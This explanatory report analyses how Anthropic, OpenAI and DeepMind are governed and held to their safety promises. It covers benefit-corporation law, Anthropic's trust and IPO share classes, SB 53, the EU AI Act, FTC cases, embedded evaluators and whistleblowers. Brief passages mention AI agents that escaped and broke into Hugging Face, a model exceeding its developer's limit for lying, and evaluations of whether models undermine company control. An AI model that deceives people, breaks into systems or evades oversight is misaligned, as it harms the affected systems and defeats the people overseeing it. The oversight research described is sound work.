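Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against other interests. Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) gives none of these interests a fixed weight. A decision meets the standard if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose an option that nobody of sound judgement would approve. If a model were ready to sell but its last safety tests would take two more months, directors could probably satisfy the law by either waiting or launching, as long as they had studied the question first.

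The legal form makes a bigger difference when somebody wants to buy the company. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must usually seek the highest price, a rule called Revlon after a 1986 case. Delaware's Court of Chancery has held that the rule does not bind a benefit corporation's directors, because it conflicts with their duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of others, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

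In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer to buy the company was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. A benefit corporation's directors could refuse such an offer, but they could also accept it.

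A stock-market listing makes it far easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty. While Anthropic was private, they needed a 2% stake, which is now about 340 million shares, worth roughly $30 billion at the closing price on 20 November. For listed companies, the Delaware Code also accepts a stake worth $2 million, or about 22,500 shares at that price.

Such suits are still likely to be rare. Investors who want higher returns have little reason to complain that the company neglected the public, and those who think it is too generous have a motive to sue but must overcome the same lenient standard. The charter can also free directors from paying damages unless they had a conflict of interest. Few benefit corporations have public shareholders. ABC News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, all far smaller than Anthropic.

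There might also be little evidence for a lawsuit. A benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the board normally sets the objectives and the standards for judging them.

Anthropic did not think the benefit corporation's legal form was enough. It wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders".

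### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to make up for that weakness. The Trust holds Class T stock, which has no financial value and no vote on general shareholder matters. Its one important right is to elect and remove certain directors, whose number was to rise gradually (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, although its choice for one seat needs an additional approval (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

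Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying a board committee, and neither shareholders nor the public vote on the choice. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

Anthropic's trust has five seats, four of which were filled when the company filed to go public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. One of the first trustees was a safety researcher,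 Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, and they receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If they object, they must persuade the directors they elected or replace them. Those directors owe the same legal duties as the rest of the board and do not have to follow the trustees' instructions.

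The Trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted that Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For several months before the listing, the Trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others, although they were entitled to a majority.

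Shareholders can change the Trust, but outsiders can't easily check the rules for doing so. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. loops found no such override in the company's charter before the listing and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

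Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust under the new structure. Employees receive another special class of shares, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. If he is right, the Trust is weakest when the staff side with the chief executive, as they did when OpenAI's board was defeated in 2023. Anthropic's staff would have a vote, so they would not need to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did.

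### What the listing changed

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public on Nasdaq. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it also issued one Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares split the other 49.9% of the vote.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would normally mean losing most of their votes. Class F lets each founder keep a say in the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their shares, though a founder who sells too many can lose that say. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its vote follows the split among Class A holders. Class T has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer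 than three founders for 90 days.

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Seats the Trust fills | Four | Four |
| Seats ordinary shareholders fill | Two, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei | Three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| Seat for holders of preferred shares | One | None |

The Trust therefore kept its seats, and outside investors lost the only seat reserved for them. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share on the market still could not elect a director. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety, but it would protect the founders equally well if they wanted to spend less.

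Investors without votes can still put pressure on Anthropic. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, mostly or entirely in non-voting shares, and both also sell it computing power. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares do not, such as rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses its rent, though there is no sign that any supplier has used those rights to influence the company. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within a year of September 2026, so it can't easily give up several months of sales.

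On the other hand, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from selling the new shares, enough to cover those bills even if a model were late. The listing has made a delay more affordable in the short run, but the company's long-term commitments of about $900 billion make a permanent retreat much harder.

### The risks Anthropic disclosed

Companies that sell shares to the public must warn buyers of the risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's warnings include its dispute with the Pentagon, damage to Amodei's reputation, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Anthropic also told investors that Class A shareholders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

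The warning most relevant to the mission is Anthropic's statement that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and lower the share price, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report on a draft. An investor who has read this would struggle to claim later that the company hid its priorities. But the warning permits Anthropic to sacrifice profit and doesn't require it to.

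As one example, Anthropic says in the filing that it chose not to build image and video generators so it could devote its computing power to research and safety. It is hard to know how much Anthropic gave up, because a company that sells mainly to businesses might have skipped those products anyway.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic still promises two delays in its safety policy, both for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If he is right, those promises cover the kind of model the business most needs.

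### DeepMind's terms of sale

Google bought DeepMind, a small London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Its founders had reportedly rejected Facebook, partly because Facebook would not accept an ethics board. Google agreed to create one. In a 2015 interview, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said Google had also agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

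The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had signed an agreement before Google bought DeepMind, giving an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Neither company has published the agreement, and Google never announced who sat on the board. According to published accounts, the board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. There is no public record of any decision it made.

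DeepMind's founders then sought a more independent legal structure, like those that nonprofits use, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. The talks lasted for years. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended them and that DeepMind's managers had told staff the month before. DeepMind responded that it had explored several structures with Alphabet and still had operational autonomy and its parent's full support.

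DeepMind had little bargaining power by then because Alphabet owned all of it, paid for its research and had recently written off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined laboratory builds the Gemini models. The Pentagon now uses Gemini, so Google has dropped the military condition as Hassabis described it.

A takeover condition is weak because the sellers who negotiated it either take their money and leave or become employees of the buyer. DeepMind's former shareholders had no obvious reason to sue Google over an inactive ethics board, and its founders would have had to sue their employer. A condition is more likely to last if an outside party, such as a charity or a university, also signs the contract and can enforce it after the sale.

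### The promises about patients' data

DeepMind's health unit made its promises to hospitals and patients after the takeover. From 2015 it worked with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on Streams, an app that alerted doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free gave the unit access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the hospitals had broken the law, in part because they had not properly told patients how their records were being used.

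DeepMind tried to restore trust by promising never to link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and by appointing a panel of independent reviewers in 2016. The reviewers could question staff, examine contracts and publish their findings. In their 2018 report, they asked how far the unit could resist if Alphabet later told it to break a promise.

That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that the panel would close. It argued that a panel built for a British unit would not suit a global one, and said the hospitals would still decide how anyone used their data. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free agreement, called the move a betrayal of the promise to keep the data apart from Google.

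DeepMind clearly dropped independent review. What happened to its data promise is less clear, but the evidence suggests it was narrowed. Nobody has shown that Google combined the records with people's accounts or used them for advertising, and the hospitals' contracts continued to forbid this. But once Streams became a Google product, patient data was connected to one, so the promise no longer held as DeepMind had worded it.

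The hospitals had more power than the reviewers because Google needed their agreement to take over the contracts. Five National Health Service trusts signed new contracts in 2019, and a sixth, Yeovil, did not. The patients had much less power. One sued on behalf of all 1.6 million over the original transfer of records, but the English courts rejected the case in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024 because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim.

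### Do all three companies follow the money?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the main corporate structures. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. She describes Alphabet as a conventional for-profit company. OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque also examined each company's conduct and considered ways to enforce its mission. If structure mattered a great deal, the companies should have behaved differently from one another.

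She concludes that they did not, and that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of AI, arguing that companies that must keep raising money to train and run models cannot risk disappointing investors, regardless of their charters. Anthropic, for example, lost $1.26 billion from operations in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion.

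The comparison has only three companies, all competing for the same chips, staff and customers. OpenAI also changed its structure while the market was changing, so its history can't separate the two effects. The evidence fits the view that structure has less influence than competition, but it can't show that structure has none.

Her conclusion is also too sweeping. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of several billion dollars in revenue, which is hard to describe as following the money, even if the refusal may have earned it goodwill. But Amodei announced the refusal, and nothing public suggests that the Trust or the charter required it. Google, which had no special structure, gave up its drone contract in 2018 after its employees protested.

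The evidence that a governance structure altered a decision is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. The OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee twice formally asked the company to delay a model, using a power that an ordinary company's committee would not have had. The equivalent for Anthropic's Trust would be the directors it chose outvoting the managers, and no such vote has become public.

The companies dispute that mission and profit usually conflict. Anthropic describes AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing" in its filing, and OpenAI argues that it can't pursue its mission without investors' money. They are often right, since business customers want reliable models and a company with no revenue would have no advanced models to study. But their argument doesn't address Lévesque's point about the occasions when the two do conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's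 Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### What a real test would look like

| Device | Who holds the power | Who can remove it | Has anyone used it? | A real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-corporation duty | Directors; shareholders with a large enough stake can sue | The board and a majority of the voting shares | Not known to have forced an AI company to change a decision | Directors refuse a lucrative sale or launch, and investors sue |
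| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | To appoint directors | Its directors outvote the managers on a major release |
| Anthropic's founder share | Seven co-founders | It ends when fewer than three remain | Too new to judge | Public shareholders demand a change that would weaken safety |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Members whom Google did not name | In practice, Google | No known decision | DeepMind builds a system that the board says Google must not control |
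| DeepMind Health's reviewers | The panel | DeepMind, which closed it in 2018 | It published critical reports | Google absorbs the unit; the panel did not survive |
| Hospital contracts | Each hospital trust | Both parties, by agreement | Yeovil did not move to Google | Google asks to use the records for another purpose |

Anthropic might face a test if outside evaluators wanted another three months to examine a model while a competitor was about to release a similar one. If the founders wanted to launch and the Trust's four directors voted to wait, the launch would stop, at least on paper. The founders could then ask employees, many of whom would own shares that had just lost value, to help them overrule the Trust. The trustees would have to explain their decision well enough to persuade the staff, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023.

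## Can regulators, auditors and staff hold a company to its word?

Regulators can now punish an AI company for breaking its published safety rules, but American law mostly lets the company weaken those rules first. Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI see far more than the public does, but they can't order either company to do anything. Employees are often the first to know when their company breaks a promise, and they may lose their jobs for saying so.

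### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made California the first state with a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

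The duty to follow the framework makes a voluntary promise legally binding. In August 2025 xAI released a model that scored well above the company's own limit for lying, and the company faced little beyond criticism. If a large developer ignored a limit like that today, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, a bill analysis from the California Legislature says. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk.

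That is a small sum for the largest companies. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every twelve minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and demands for internal documents, which may worry a company more than the penalty.

A company may legally weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a short reason within thirty days. Suppose a framework promises that outside biologists will test every model before release. If the company skips the test, it breaks the law. But on a literal reading, its managers could delete the promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. In the meantime, the law would still forbid the company from making misleading statements about whether it is following its framework.

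Vague promises are hard to enforce even when nobody changes them. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some safeguards. To penalize OpenAI, the attorney general would first have had to prove that the company was misreading its own ambiguous framework. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

Lawmakers had considered a stronger version. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined a draft in August 2025 that still required independent audits, which the final law does not. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists other cuts. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and companies no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models they use only internally. They instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services,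 so officials may learn of a danger without the public knowing.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Under the EU AI Act, companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, regardless of what they have promised. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

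Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, explaining what changed and why. They can weaken the framework, but a weaker one may no longer satisfy the Act. The EU therefore sets a minimum standard that California does not. Nobody knows yet how demanding that standard is, because no court has ruled on a company's framework.

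The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on the first nine months of 2026 alone, 3% of Anthropic's revenue would be about $1 billion.

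By early December the Commission had only requested information about the escaped agents. The Act's research exclusions may exempt part of what OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### When a changed promise becomes deception

In an early privacy case, the FTC, which can challenge misleading business claims, objected separately to a company breaking a promise and to changing it retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, then rented it to marketers. The FTC called this deceptive. Gateway later rewrote its policy to allow the sharing and applied the change to information collected under the old policy, which the FTC called unfair. Gateway settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the information.

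The FTC did not object to a new policy for new customers. An AI company that openly drops a safety promise before releasing its next model is in a similar position, because that model's customers never relied on the old promise. The company faces more legal risk if it keeps advertising a test that it no longer runs. The FTC can also treat a change as unfair when people have relied on the promise and can no longer switch, as in the N-Data case, but few chatbot users would find it that hard to switch.

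The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. It has pursued exaggerated claims about AI products, such as DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" in 2024, but it has brought no publicly known case over a safety framework. States can go further. California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI partly alleges that the company made false statements about its safeguards, but it doesn't challenge the company's right to change its rules.

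A stock-market listing adds shareholders to the possible enforcers. Anthropic's shareholders can now sue if a false statement about safety misled them and cost them money. American courts often dismiss such claims when the statement was only a vague expression of good intentions, which gives a listed company a reason to word its safety promises vaguely.

| Law | Who can act | Main sanction | May the company weaken its own text? | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
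|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days | No public penalty |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; limits on selling the model | Yes, but it must still control systemic risk | Requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Laws against deceptive claims | FTC and state attorneys general | Court or agency orders; some states can also seek penalties | Yes, if it does so openly and for the future | California's lawsuit against OpenAI, still undecided |

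### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

These laws do little if nobody outside the company knows what it did. Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

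In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. He committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

METR had already started work at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

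Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories defined beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of its first reports using this access, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. An outsider with only public documents would have struggled to challenge Anthropic's reading of its own threshold.

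The same work also showed how much a company can still hide. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its conclusions, so readers know where they have to trust METR's judgement.

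OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Its findings, after redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Two reports, after redactions; what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
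| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Results for released models only, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI, two planned assessments | First, records and versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, after redactions and possibly a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some lessons; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

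Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six from Apollo to examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control of them. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can say so. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit, but it would be harder to defend for a broken promise.

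The assessors themselves say this is not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

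OpenAI therefore narrowed Altman's promise about two months after he made it, though a later phase could restore it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches a similar conclusion but credits OpenAI for choosing credible groups when nobody forced it to. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose role looks to him much like contract work.

Transluce can't stop a release itself, but it will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can. It can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee.

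### Who can end the arrangement?

Both programmes depend on the companies' consent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that its staff are too close socially to Anthropic's to count as independent auditors in the usual sense. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

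Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank can't send an examiner away after a critical report, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change. If Anthropic expelled METR, the main penalty would be embarrassment. That would matter while customers and politicians are paying attention, but it might not protect METR if its work threatened an important product.

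Legislation could remove the companies' power to end the arrangement. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require leading companies to admit outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need standards to measure against, someone to report failures to, and rules that make companies fix them. Anthropic has set a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

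Even a fully independent auditor would have trouble checking some promises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a promised test but may not be able to tell whether the test proved anything. Cotra recommends publishing more of the evidence, which redactions prevent.

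### How companies responded to earlier findings

Outsiders had reported many problems before these programmes began. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and independent organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in a named model or company. Of those 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 (86%) of the 179.

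The figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific step, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed the problem would count as unresponsive. But outsiders can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, and a company that repairs its models has little reason to hide the repair unless it fears lawsuits or wants to avoid helping attackers.

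Governments did little to make up for this. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had some effect on policy, but only one case involved binding action. Nearly all of these reports came from outsiders with less access than METR now has at Anthropic. Better access should produce better findings, but it does not oblige a company to act on them.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

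- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, give it a narrow task and still meet the deadline for hiring one. Each company also sets its own internal standards, so an auditor who checks compliance with them may be checking very little.

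The companies may still feel pressure to comply. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the government task force that agreed the deadlines, wrote the Pentagon's case for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. A company that depends on federal contracts would think carefully before ignoring him, but this pressure lasts only as long as the administration cares about the accord.

A company could make its pledges more binding by copying them into its safety framework. SB 53 would then require the company to follow them, at least until it changed the framework. If it told customers that an outside auditor had checked its models when none had, it might also face a deception case.

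### Staff who speak up

Employees can see things that regulators and assessors cannot, but companies can pressure them to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it.

SB 53 bars companies from using contracts or policies to stop "covered employees" from reporting serious dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general or federal authorities, and from retaliating against them if they do. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company directly, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But "covered employees" are only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team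 who discovers a skipped test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protection, whereas the EU's rules for people who report breaches of the AI Act cover them.

Some employees resign and say why, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI in 2024. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the company also loses someone who might have noticed later problems.

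Staff have more power when they act together, as they did at Google against a drone contract and at OpenAI against the board that had dismissed Altman. They will enforce a promise only if they care more about it than about what they would lose by enforcing it.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

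The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company may reasonably punish an employee who leaks its security arrangements, even to a friendly evaluator. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 might not help them, because it protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these.

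The dismissals may also make assessors' work harder. Five weeks later, OpenAI introduced its programme with lists of approved employees and rules for confirming what they say. Clear rules could protect staff, who now know which conversations the company allows. But under them, an employee who wants to warn an assessor about something OpenAI would rather keep quiet may first have to tell OpenAI.

### Who would notice a shortened test?

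Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release, but the company allows only three days. The employees who arranged the test would know at once. An embedded assessor would probably find out if testing was within the assessor's agreed scope, and could publish this unless the company redacted it. California's attorney general and the European Commission probably wouldn't know until the employees, the assessor or the company told them.

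Once they knew of the violation, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million, and the Commission could demand more tests or restrict the model in Europe. The FTC would need evidence that the company had misled consumers about the testing. If the company had openly changed its framework to promise three days of testing before the release, only the Commission would still have a case, and it would have to show that three days was too short to assess the risk properly.
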